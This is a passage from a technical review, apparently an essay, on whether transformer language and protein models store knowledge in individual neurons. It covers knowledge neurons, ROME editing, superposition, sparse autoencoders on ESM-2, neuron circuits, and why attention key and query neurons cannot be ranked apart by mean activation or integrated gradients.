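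So the main experiment on enzymes has no precedent in the cited work, and the two sets of results measure different things. Zeroing four neurons in a working model tests whether a fact depends on them, whereas keeping only 1 per cent of the neurons in the projections tests whether a badly damaged attention mechanism can still support a classification.

The studies use the same scoring formula differently. Dai and colleagues scored neurons for one fact at a time, then filtered out those that depended on the wording. Nori and colleagues averaged each weight's score over the whole test set, then averaged over weights to get a score for each neuron. This favours neurons that help with the six-way classification in general, and gives a low score to a neuron that is decisive for one rare motif but irrelevant elsewhere. Nori and colleagues did no comparable filtering, though they could have used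 related enzymes that share a motif but differ elsewhere, as Dai and colleagues used paraphrases.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which locates facts by layer and token rather than by neuron.

The method runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carries information that matters for the answer. Repeating the third run for every token and layer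 maps where such information is.

The late layers at the end of the prompt and the middle layers at the last token of the subject stood out. The first region is unsurprising, because the model is about to produce the answer there. When Meng and colleagues separated the contributions of attention and the feed-forward block, the effect at the subject came mainly from the feed-forward block. They proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks look up facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

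They then used the proposal to edit facts. Their method, ROME, treats the block's second linear layer as a memory whose input is the pattern of hidden activations that the subject produces. It changes the weights slightly so that this pattern leads to a new answer, while the layer's outputs for other patterns stay nearly the same. After such an edit, a model can output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, often even when the prompt is paraphrased.

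This is better evidence that the feed-forward block holds the knowledge than that single neurons do. ROME's weight edit can change the value vectors of many hidden neurons at once. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* leaves ROME out of its comparison of methods because ROME locates layers rather than neurons.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues raised a more serious problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. They compared tracing effects with edit success fact by fact and found essentially no relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. Tracing still added little to the prediction in several variants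 of the editing task that should have suited it better.

One response is that the two methods measure different things, which seems right. Tracing follows information while the model recalls a fact. An edit succeeds if the changed weights can produce a new answer, and a layer can do that by overriding what earlier layers supplied. But then a successful edit is no longer evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made, so this response defends tracing by giving up the argument from editing. The argument from the value vectors that Dai and colleagues rewrote fails for the same reason. Edits to attention weights can also change facts, which makes editing an even less reliable guide to where facts are stored.

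### Larger models and longer answers

Everything so far is history by the standards of the field. BERT is small, its answers in these experiments were single words, and newer language models use a different feed-forward block. In models such as Llama, each hidden neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \big((xW_U) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_G)\big)\,W_D$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. The matrix $W_U$ serves as the memory keys, $W_D$ holds the value vectors, and $W_G$ acts as a gate that strengthens or weakens each neuron.

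A 2025 paper on query-relevant neurons adapted Dai and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden neurons each. To get around the one-word limit, it made each question multiple choice, so the model had to produce only a letter. The questions covered six school subjects, such as biology and geography, and facts in six languages.

This creates a new source of false positives, because some neurons will promote the letter B whatever the question. The method handles them in two steps. It multiplies each neuron's attribution score by

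$$\log\frac{|C|}{n + 1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n$ is the number for which the neuron passed the threshold. A neuron that turns up everywhere therefore gets a low score. The method then discards any neuron that turns up in more than 30 per cent of cases. Many of those were in the top layers and promoted option letters, punctuation or words like "and". An average of about 11 to 17 neurons per question remained, depending on the subject or language.

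The test was whether changing these neurons affected their own question more than unrelated ones. A ratio of 1 means that the effect was no larger for the right question:

| How the neurons were chosen | School subjects: set to zero | School subjects: doubled | Languages: set to zero | Languages: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
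| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Query-relevant neurons | 5.6 | 4.4 | 36.0 | 41.2 |

In the third row, on school subjects, the adapted method of Dai and colleagues did no better than choosing neurons by activation. Its success in BERT didn't carry over to a larger model and a different kind of question until the researchers removed the general-purpose neurons. The last row shows that fairly specific neurons exist, although ratios like these can get large just because the effect on unrelated questions is close to zero.

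*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* also reports a harsher test, which doubled or zeroed the neurons it had tied to each answer. This flipped the model's answer, from right to wrong or the reverse, in 12.6 to 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.3 per cent for random neurons. Most answers therefore stayed the same even when the neurons tied to them were zeroed.

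The neurons were also less specific to a school subject than to a language. Any two subjects shared between 35 and 49 per cent of their neurons, while any two languages shared at most 13 per cent. The paper takes this to mean that single neurons often store concepts from several subjects. Like the work on BERT, it considered only feed-forward neurons, so it can't show that the feed-forward block holds more knowledge than attention does. The enzyme study has the opposite limitation.

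### Keeping only the active neurons

*DART-ing Through the Drift* (Tyagi, Cen and colleagues, 2026) applies a preservation test to feed-forward neurons, though its purpose is to reduce the compute needed to run models. It starts from the idea that processing a given text requires only some of the model's knowledge neurons. Its method, DART, sums the squares of each hidden neuron's activations over a stretch of text, keeps the neurons with the highest totals and switches off the rest. DART requires no further training and prunes some layers more heavily than others.

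With 70 per cent of the feed-forward neurons off and attention intact, Llama-3.1-8B lost far more on some benchmarks than on others:

| Benchmark | Full model (per cent correct) | 30 per cent of feed-forward neurons kept | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 79.32 | 64.58 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 74.51 | 65.98 | 50 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 66.61 | 34.14 | 25 |
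| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 56.66 | 29.35 | 25 |

The pruned model kept about 73 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag, but only 22 per cent on MMLU and 14 per cent on MedMCQA. Accuracy also fell most of the way to chance on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that Tyagi and colleagues group with the general tasks. DART still beat two other pruning methods on all four benchmarks in the table.

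Removing most feed-forward neurons hurts performance on questions that depend on knowledge, which fits the view that these neurons hold it but doesn't prove it. The result fits poorly with the idea that a small, active set of neurons holds what a model needs for a subject, because DART kept the most active 30 per cent and most of the subject knowledge was still lost. Either the knowledge is spread across many weakly active neurons, or activation is a bad way to find the neurons that hold it. The activation baselines in BERT and Llama-2 both support the second explanation but don't rule out the first.

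DART also finds that the set of useful feed-forward neurons changes with the topic. A model pruned for one topic can become incoherent when the text moves on to another. DART therefore monitors the output of the attention layers and reselects the neurons when this output drifts far enough from its earlier average. In a test on 500 prompts with half the feed-forward neurons turned off, reselection raised the overlap with the full model's text from 0.27 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows only that different texts need different neurons, although Tyagi and colleagues treat attention as the signal that the topic has changed and the feed-forward neurons as the store of knowledge.

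### Building the memory on purpose

All of these studies try to interpret a block that training has already shaped, and whose input mixes information from many tokens. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, took the opposite approach and trained models whose feed-forward blocks can't be anything except a memory. In an ordinary transformer, the block receives the hidden state after attention has changed it. In MemoryLLM, the block in every layer receives the token's original embedding $X_0$ instead:

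$$X_{L+1} = X_L + \mathrm{Attn}(X_L) + \mathrm{FF}_L(X_0)$$

Here $X_L$ is the hidden state entering layer $L$. The block's output now depends only on which token it is processing, not on the context, so a table with one row per token could replace the whole block. The researchers propose doing this to save memory on the graphics card.

Grouping tokens by the hidden neurons they activated put personal names in one group, places in another and punctuation in a third, so similar tokens use similar parts of the memory.

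Jaiswal and colleagues then multiplied the output of the feed-forward blocks by a number below one and compared the effect across tasks. When they halved the output, accuracy fell by 39 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 70 per cent on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Scores on tasks they class as reasoning fell by between 1 and 11 per cent. They conclude that the feed-forward memory matters more for recall than for reasoning.

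The comparison is weaker than those numbers make it look. On WinoGrande, one of the reasoning tasks, the intact model scored 52 per cent, and guessing gives 50, so the score had little room to fall. LAMBADA is also an odd test of recall, since its designers chose passages in which the missing word depends on the broader context. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, provides better evidence because the model started at 70 per cent, well above chance, and lost only 3 per cent of that score.

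With this design, MemoryLLM predicted ordinary web text less well than a standard transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 22.1 compared with 19.7 at 737 million parameters. Jaiswal and colleagues nearly closed the gap in a larger model by giving some of the feed-forward parameters access to the hidden state again. This suggests that ordinary feed-forward blocks use the context that attention supplies, as well as looking up facts about single tokens.

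For a protein model, that context would matter even more. MemoryLLM has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and a token that spells a surname or a city has many facts attached to it. Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, so a feed-forward memory that received only the current one could store 20 fixed outputs per layer and nothing about motifs. If ESM-2's feed-forward neurons hold knowledge of motifs, they depend on attention to first bring in information about neighbouring amino acids, and the key projections help determine which ones.

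## The case that knowledge is not stored in single neurons

Both positions so far rest on the assumption that individual neurons hold knowledge, though they differ on which neurons do. If that assumption is wrong, Nori and colleagues could have ranked ESM-2's neurons correctly and still learned little about where the model stores its knowledge of motifs.

### Neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues argue that feed-forward weights store "token expression patterns" (tendencies to produce certain tokens in certain contexts) rather than knowledge. They took the method that Dai and colleagues had used for facts and applied it to grammar, where right and wrong are easier to define. For example, "those horses" is correct and "that horses" is not, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

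One experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "this" or "these". Integrated gradients repeatedly identified the same two neurons in BERT. One, in the tenth layer, appeared for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". The other, in the eleventh, appeared for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that".

When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely and most singular words became more likely. This held even for words that had not been used to find the neuron, and by the usual standards of this research the result is a success.

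But "scattered" also became less likely, and it isn't a plural word. It appears more often before plural nouns, but English also allows "scattered rioting". The neuron's effect therefore seems to depend at least partly on which words tend to occur together, rather than on the grammatical rule.

Editing the neurons also rarely changed which word BERT preferred. BERT preferred the correct word in all of the original sentence pairs before the edit and in 94.8 per cent of them afterwards. In three similar tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, the researchers cite earlier measurements in which Dai and colleagues' editing method succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

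ROME, which edits a whole feed-forward layer, did much better on the exact fact it was changing, succeeding at least 96 per cent of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. But it scored much lower on test sets of reversals and synonyms. For example, after an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

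Whether this rules out stored knowledge depends on the definition. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to carry over to equivalent statements. For example, someone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital can also say which country has Ottawa as its capital. A single neuron could hardly meet this standard, because it applies to a whole pattern of answers, so the definition nearly rules out knowledge neurons without any experiment. Nori and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only a component that expresses understanding of important information, and the plural neuron probably meets it.

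The failed edits are also weaker evidence than they look. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer in both directions before the edit, so something in the model supports the reversed answer, and ROME did not change it. That is a good reason to doubt that every phrasing of the fact draws on one location, but it doesn't show that the edited weights held no part of the fact.

In a protein model, there is almost no distinction between token patterns and knowledge, because a motif is a pattern of tokens. A neuron that made glycine more likely at the right place in a motif would hold the sort of knowledge that Nori and colleagues propose. But the problem with "scattered" still applies, because a neuron that helps to identify hydrolases might respond to a motif or only to an amino acid that is common in hydrolases.

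### Three features in two neurons

Even a neuron with a large and reliable effect may not correspond to any single feature. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature uses a combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, A, B and C, which rarely occur together. It can give them directions spaced evenly around a circle:

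$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When B is present, the first neuron's activation is −0.5 and the second's is 0.87. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of these activations with the feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. With B present, that gives 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The same method works for A and C, so two neurons can represent three features perfectly as long as only one is present at a time. If A and B occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1 because they share the same neurons.

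Setting one neuron to zero changes the readings as follows:

| Feature present | Readings without the first neuron | Readings without the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | A 0, B 0, C 0 | A 1, B 0, C 0 |
| B | A 0, B 0.75, C 0 | A 0, B 0.25, C 0.25 |
| C | A 0, B 0, C 0.75 | A 0, B 0.25, C 0.25 |

Removing the first neuron eliminates feature A, and keeping only that neuron preserves A completely. The same neuron also carries a quarter of the signal for each of features B and C. A researcher who tested only A would miss this and conclude that the neuron stores A. The second neuron mostly carries the difference between B and C and has no feature of its own. Without it, the network can't tell B and C apart.

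A also seems to match the first neuron only because of how the directions happen to line up. If we turn all three by 90 degrees, the intact network gives the same readings, because the angles between the directions haven't changed. But now the second neuron looks like it stores A. If we turn them by 45 degrees instead, the two neurons share A equally.

### Biological concepts in ESM-2

Simon and Zou argue that ESM-2 8M, the model in the enzyme study, represents most biological concepts in superposition. They searched for the concepts with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrite each hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few of them:

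$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and training pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero for any given token. On the toy network, an ideal sparse autoencoder would recover A, B and C as three separate dictionary entries. For each layer of ESM-2 8M, Simon and Zou trained a dictionary of 10,240 features from the 320 coordinates of the hidden state.

They then compared the features with 433 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. The annotations included binding sites, motifs and domains. A feature counted as a match if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. They calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain. A feature that picked out two conserved positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long therefore got full credit for finding the domain.

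For comparison, they scored the 320 hidden-state coordinates, which they call neurons, in the same way. They also shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new sparse autoencoders on the scrambled model:

| | Hidden-state coordinates | Sparse-autoencoder features | Features from the shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Most units in any layer that matched a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
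| Most concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The dictionary from the shuffled model, used as a control, still had hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for the biological annotations. So the matches to those annotations depend on what ESM-2 learned, and thousands of candidate features alone are not enough to produce them.

Still, comparing 46 matching coordinates with 2,548 matching features exaggerates the gap, because there are 32 times as many features as coordinates. In the best layers, about 14 per cent of coordinates and 25 per cent of features matched a concept. Many features also share a concept. Three, for instance, respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, a large family of enzymes. The difference between 15 and 143 concepts is more informative, although having more features also gives more chances to match a concept.

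The baseline was also at a disadvantage because Simon and Zou treated only high values as active, after rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest. A coordinate that marked a concept with a strongly negative value would have scored badly, as the first neuron in the toy network would for B and C.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses some of these features. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this repeat. When the researchers strengthened any of these three features at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a masked position three places later. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the edited position.

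None of this measures key neurons. A key neuron computes a weighted sum of all 320 coordinates of the hidden state, so it could respond to a direction that no single coordinate matches. It could therefore detect one motif cleanly even if the hidden state stores features in superposition. But each layer has only 320 key neurons, so if the hidden state contains thousands of features that matter to attention, most of them can't have a dedicated key neuron.

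### More than one set of neurons per fact

Superposition makes one neuron serve several features. Redundancy is nearly the opposite problem, in which several sets of neurons can serve the same fact.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* gives an example in which suppressing either of two sets of neurons barely changes the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both sharply lowers it. Each set may also help with other facts, so the sets aren't simply spare copies. The paper reports such neurons in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual models, so they don't arise just because a model stores each fact once per language.

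In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, the same researchers (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) later measured the effect more carefully. They grouped a fact's neurons by the strength of the connections between them, then kept the groups that could each support the answer. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups reduced the answer's probability by 9.3 per cent on average, while suppressing all of them reduced it by 55.6 per cent. If each group had added its own share, suppressing some of them should have reduced the probability by about 28 per cent, since half the groups were suppressed on average. The remaining groups seem to compensate for much of the loss.

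However, the method selects groups partly because each can support the answer alone, so some of the redundancy found in the test comes from the selection itself. The pairs from the 2023 method did badly in the same test. Suppressing one neuron of a pair made the answer 0.8 per cent more likely, and suppressing both made it only 0.9 per cent less likely. So the evidence for redundancy in GPT-2 comes almost entirely from the later method. Even with that method, suppressing every group left 44 per cent of the answer's probability, either because the search missed some neurons or because the rest of the network compensated.

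Redundancy would complicate the enzyme result. If several sets of neurons in the query, key and value projections could each support the classification, a preservation test could succeed with any of them. The surviving key neurons would then be just one sufficient set, and the heatmaps wouldn't show the others.

### Labels for individual neurons

Those who think single neurons store knowledge can point to neurons with recognisable and useful roles. The broadest attempt to find such neurons in protein models is Banerjee and colleagues' automated labelling of ESM-2.

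The procedure may make neurons look more specialised than they are. It prompted a language model to identify the one or two most important features shared by a neuron's top proteins and describe them in one sentence, so a neuron that responded to three unrelated things would still get a single label.

Banerjee and colleagues also don't report how well the chosen labels predicted activations on new proteins. Simon and Zou ran a similar test on 1,200 sparse-autoencoder features. They used descriptions written by Claude, together with database information about each protein, to predict how strongly a feature would respond. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72.

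A more demanding test is whether reversing the sign of a neuron's activation reverses its effect. Banerjee and colleagues tried this in a 35-million-parameter version of ESM-2 by multiplying activations by a negative number. The effect on a measure of how water-repellent the protein is reversed, as the labels implied. The effect on predicted instability did not clearly change direction. For molecular weight, reversing the neurons labelled "low" and reversing those labelled "high" both produced heavier proteins. The labels had correctly predicted the effect of increasing the neurons' activations, but this result suggests that they don't fully describe what the neurons do.

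Many neurons also had labels that covered both alpha helices and beta strands, two different ways for a stretch of protein to fold. Superposition would produce such labels, but so would neurons that respond to folded structure in general.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Better evidence for neurons comes from text models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to show that feed-forward neurons can explain a model's behaviour as compactly as sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers, from Stanford University and the AI research lab Transluce, searched for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour.

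The researchers' main task was subject-verb agreement, which is close to the grammar that Niu and colleagues studied. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "like" to "likes". They scored feed-forward neurons on 300 sentence pairs for each sentence type, selected the highest scorers, and tested them on 40 new pairs. They ran a preservation test and a removal test, replacing each ablated neuron's activation with its average.

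With only about 200 of its almost 459,000 feed-forward neurons active, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Ablating those same neurons removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features needed about as many features to do equally well.

Arora and colleagues think earlier work missed this partly because it usually treated the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output as the neurons. Circuits made of those coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of hidden neurons. They suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. Nothing acts on the output coordinates separately in this way. The same is true of the hidden-state coordinates in InterPLM, so they may be a poor guide to how well neurons in general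 match concepts. In Hinjos and Urcelay's search of ESM-2 8M, the best feed-forward neurons matched annotations somewhat better than the best hidden-state coordinates did, which fits this explanation.

Each neuron in a small circuit can still have several meanings. In the toy network, feature A needs only the first neuron, which also carries part of B and C. Similarly, a task with two possible answers may need only a few neurons, each of which has many other functions on other inputs.

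The researchers examined the neurons' meaning more closely with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this one, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic labels. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

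One neuron from the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect by itself. Across 50 such questions, scaling its activation could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases. Niu and colleagues' edits to grammar neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices, but the capital neuron shows that single neurons don't always have such weak effects.

The labels are less convincing than the steering. The researchers hand-picked the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and left out the other 234. Even among the 23, the "Dallas" group includes a neuron whose label is mainly about Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

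Models can be trained to have neurons that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to be zero, so each neuron can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the hidden state. The circuits for simple tasks often contain neurons that match natural concepts. But at a given size, sparser weights make the model less capable. This suggests that ordinary models benefit from spreading features across neurons, and that training does not produce easily interpretable neurons by default.

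### Why key neurons are a harder case

The success with feed-forward neurons doesn't carry over to key neurons. Arora and colleagues' scoring method treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't credit a key neuron for its effect on them. Their tests on feed-forward neurons also left attention running, so the 200 neurons are enough for agreement only when every key projection in the model is working too.

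Their explanation for why hidden neurons work so well also counts against key neurons, because no non-linear function acts on each key coordinate separately. In ESM-2, the rotary step treats a head's 16 coordinates as eight distinct pairs, but the choice of axes within a pair is arbitrary. If we change the weights to rotate a pair by the same fixed angle in every query and key, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions.

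Rotating the query and key axes together changes what individual key neurons respond to, but leaves the model's predictions identical for every protein. Suppose that one key neuron responds strongly to the histidine at the end of a motif and its partner does not respond at all. After a 45-degree rotation, both respond equally, and ablating one of them has a different effect from ablating the original neuron. Training might still favour one version of the model, for instance because of how the optimiser adjusts each weight, but the attention formula does not. Ablating both neurons in a pair together would avoid the problem, since that removes the same part of the attention score whatever the rotation.

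## What removing a key neuron does to attention

A key affects a transformer's output only through its product with a query. This limits what ablation tests and importance scores can reveal about key neurons. It also raises the question of whether the key neurons in the smallest submodels that Nori and colleagues built had any effect. The answers below are mostly deductions from the attention formula. Nobody appears to have checked them on the fine-tuned enzyme model, and they hold only under certain assumptions.

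### Removing a key neuron or its query partner

Within one head, and leaving out the rotary step for now, the score between token $i$'s query and token $t$'s key is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$s_{it} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{c} q_{ic}\,k_{tc}$$

Zeroing key neuron $c$ sets $k_{tc}$ to zero for every token, which deletes the term for $c$ from every score. Zeroing query neuron $c$ in the same head deletes the same terms, so the two damaged models have identical scores, attention weights and predictions.

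This assumes that a neuron is one output coordinate of its projection and that ablation sets that coordinate, including its bias, to zero at every token. It also assumes that nothing rescales the queries or keys between the projections and the dot product.

For a small example, take a query of $(2, 1)$ and three tokens with keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and skip the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$:

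| | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| First key coordinate set to zero | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |
| First query coordinate set to zero | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |
| All key coordinates set to zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

Removing one coordinate moves most of the attention away from the first token. Zeroing the key neuron alone doesn't show that it stores whatever makes that token important, because zeroing the query neuron would be equally good evidence for crediting the query. The last row shows that a head without keys still outputs the plain average of the tokens' values.

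The rotary step in ESM-2 complicates this a little, because it mixes the two coordinates of each pair. If $\theta$ is the angle between the rotations at the two tokens, the pair contributes

$$\cos\theta\,(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2) + \sin\theta\,(q_2k_1 - q_1k_2)$$

to the score, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Zeroing both key coordinates removes all of this, and so does zeroing both query coordinates, so the symmetry is still exact for pairs.

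Removing a single key neuron is only approximately equivalent to removing the matching query neuron. Zeroing $k_1$ leaves the term $-q_1k_2\sin\theta$, while zeroing $q_1$ leaves $q_2k_1\sin\theta$. The difference is small when $\theta$ is small. For tokens 100 places apart, $\theta$ is only about 0.1 and 0.03 radians in the two slowest of a head's eight pairs. The fastest pair turns by a full radian per token, so the equivalence is useful there only when the whole pair is removed.

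### Why mean activation can't rank keys above queries

Suppose we multiply the weights and biases that produce both key neurons in a rotary pair by ten, and divide those of the two matching query neurons by ten. Every product of a query and a key stays the same, and so does every prediction. But the key neurons' mean activations become ten times as large, and the query neurons' become a tenth as large.

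If we multiplied all the keys in ESM-2 by ten and divided the queries by ten, selecting neurons by mean activation would strongly favour key neurons over query neurons. The opposite scaling would favour query neurons. Both versions of the model classify every enzyme identically, so we can't use the ranking to tell whether keys or queries matter more to the classification.

A programmer could make such a change as a routine implementation choice. Attention divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 4 in ESM-2 8M. Folding that division into the query weights would shrink every query activation to a quarter of its size without changing the model's predictions.

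*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that any invertible matrix can remix the key coordinates of an ordinary attention head without changing its attention scores, provided the queries undergo a compensating change. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the version with biases. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds that rotary embeddings allow only one scaling and one rotation per pair of key coordinates. A head in ESM-2 8M therefore has 16 adjustable numbers instead of 256, which is still enough to change a ranking of individual neurons.

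Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if we can change a measurement by rewriting the weights without changing the model's behaviour, the measurement describes that choice of weights rather than what the model computes. They show that the lengths of key vectors depend on the choice of weights even with rotary embeddings, because each pair of dimensions can have its own scale. The mean activation of a key neuron depends on it for the same reason.

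*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that value neurons can also be rescaled without changing the model's output, by multiplying a head's values by a constant and dividing the matching part of the output matrix $W_O$ by the same constant. When value neurons drop out first from a selection by mean activation, this may just be because their outputs are numerically small.

A reasonable objection is that ESM-2 has one particular set of weights, and training may settle on comparable scales for queries and keys. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*. They studied attention without biases under idealised training, in which gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. In that setting, the squared size of the query weights minus the squared size of the key weights never changes for each rotary pair, so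 if the two start out about equal, they stay about equal.

However, the result does not carry over to Adam, the optimiser usually used to train transformers. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) reports finding no similar laws for attention layers under a simplified version of Adam, except when every dimension is one. Nothing guarantees that queries and keys will keep similar scales in practice.

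The imbalance seems mild in the models Kim checked. Across eight public text and image models, the factors needed to balance paired projections ranged from 0.837 to 1.077. The factor rescales both projections, so at the extreme of 0.837, one projection's weights were about 1.4 times as large as the other's.

Even a small difference in the scale of the scores can strongly affect which neurons fall in the top 1 per cent. Suppose that the scores of query and key neurons followed bell curves around zero, with the curve for keys 1.4 times as wide. About 95 per cent of the top 1 per cent by absolute size would then be key neurons. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for the enzyme model, so this example shows only that a modest difference in scale could produce a selection made up almost entirely of keys.

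Mean activation also includes the constant part of a key neuron's output, which may have no effect on attention. If a key neuron outputs 5 at every token, it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Removing the neuron would therefore change no attention weight, even though it would rank highly by mean activation. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) uses the same property of softmax to show that the key projection's bias is redundant.

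A query neuron that outputs 5 at every token can matter, because it multiplies key coordinates that differ between tokens. The comparison between queries and keys is therefore uneven even if their scales match. The rotary step can make a constant key matter too, by turning it into a preference for tokens at certain distances. A constant key still has little effect in the slowest pairs, which barely rotate over the length of a protein.

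### Why integrated gradients should produce a tie

Integrated gradients avoids the scale problem because it multiplies each gradient by the value of the neuron or weight, and Kim points out that such products cancel the rescaling. If we make a key neuron ten times as large, the gradient with respect to it becomes a tenth as large, and the product stays the same.

Scores that use the gradient alone can change when weights are rescaled. Kim ranked attention heads in text classifiers by the size of their gradients, before and after rescaling queries and keys, or values and output weights. No prediction changed, but in the median of 66 tests, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. When Kim ranked heads by the effect of removing them, the top three stayed the same in all 66 tests.

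When integrated gradients changes only one neuron, that neuron's score is the probability lost by zeroing it. Keys and queries are symmetric if we ignore the rotary step, so zeroing a key neuron produces the same damaged model as zeroing its query partner. The two neurons must therefore get the same score.

The tie also holds when many neurons rise from zero together. Let $P$ be the probability of the correct class and $G_{it}$ its gradient with respect to the score $s_{it}$. By the chain rule,

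$$\sum_t k_{tc}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial k_{tc}} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{i,t} G_{it}\,q_{ic}\,k_{tc} \;=\; \sum_i q_{ic}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial q_{ic}}$$

The left side is the key neuron's gradient times its activation, summed over tokens with the signs kept, and the right side is the same sum for the query neuron. Both equal the middle expression, however the rest of the network uses the attention weights. If queries and keys follow matching paths from zero to their normal values, the equality holds at every step, so the integrals are also equal. With rotary embeddings, the total for a pair of key neurons equals the total for the matching pair of query neurons.

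The theorem by Tran and colleagues depends on the same equality. During idealised training, the squared size of a set of weights changes at a rate proportional to the sum of each weight times its gradient, so the difference between the squared sizes of the query and key weights can stay constant only if their sums are equal. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves a similar balance between the weights into and out of a hidden neuron, for simple activation functions such as ReLU.

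Nori and colleagues scored weights rather than activations, then averaged the scores over each neuron's weights. This alone shouldn't make query and key neurons score differently. Gradient times weight, summed over a neuron's input weights and bias, equals gradient times activation. Query and key neurons also have the same number of weights, so averaging keeps their scores equal.

So if selection by integrated gradients keeps key neurons but drops their query partners, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, and several of them could be.

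Leaving out the biases can affect the scores of key and query neurons differently. Without rotary position embeddings, a key's bias has no effect on attention, so its gradient is zero and omitting it doesn't change the key neuron's score. A query's bias does affect attention, and omitting it can raise or lower the query neuron's score. Nori and colleagues describe scoring each neuron's weights and don't mention biases at that stage.

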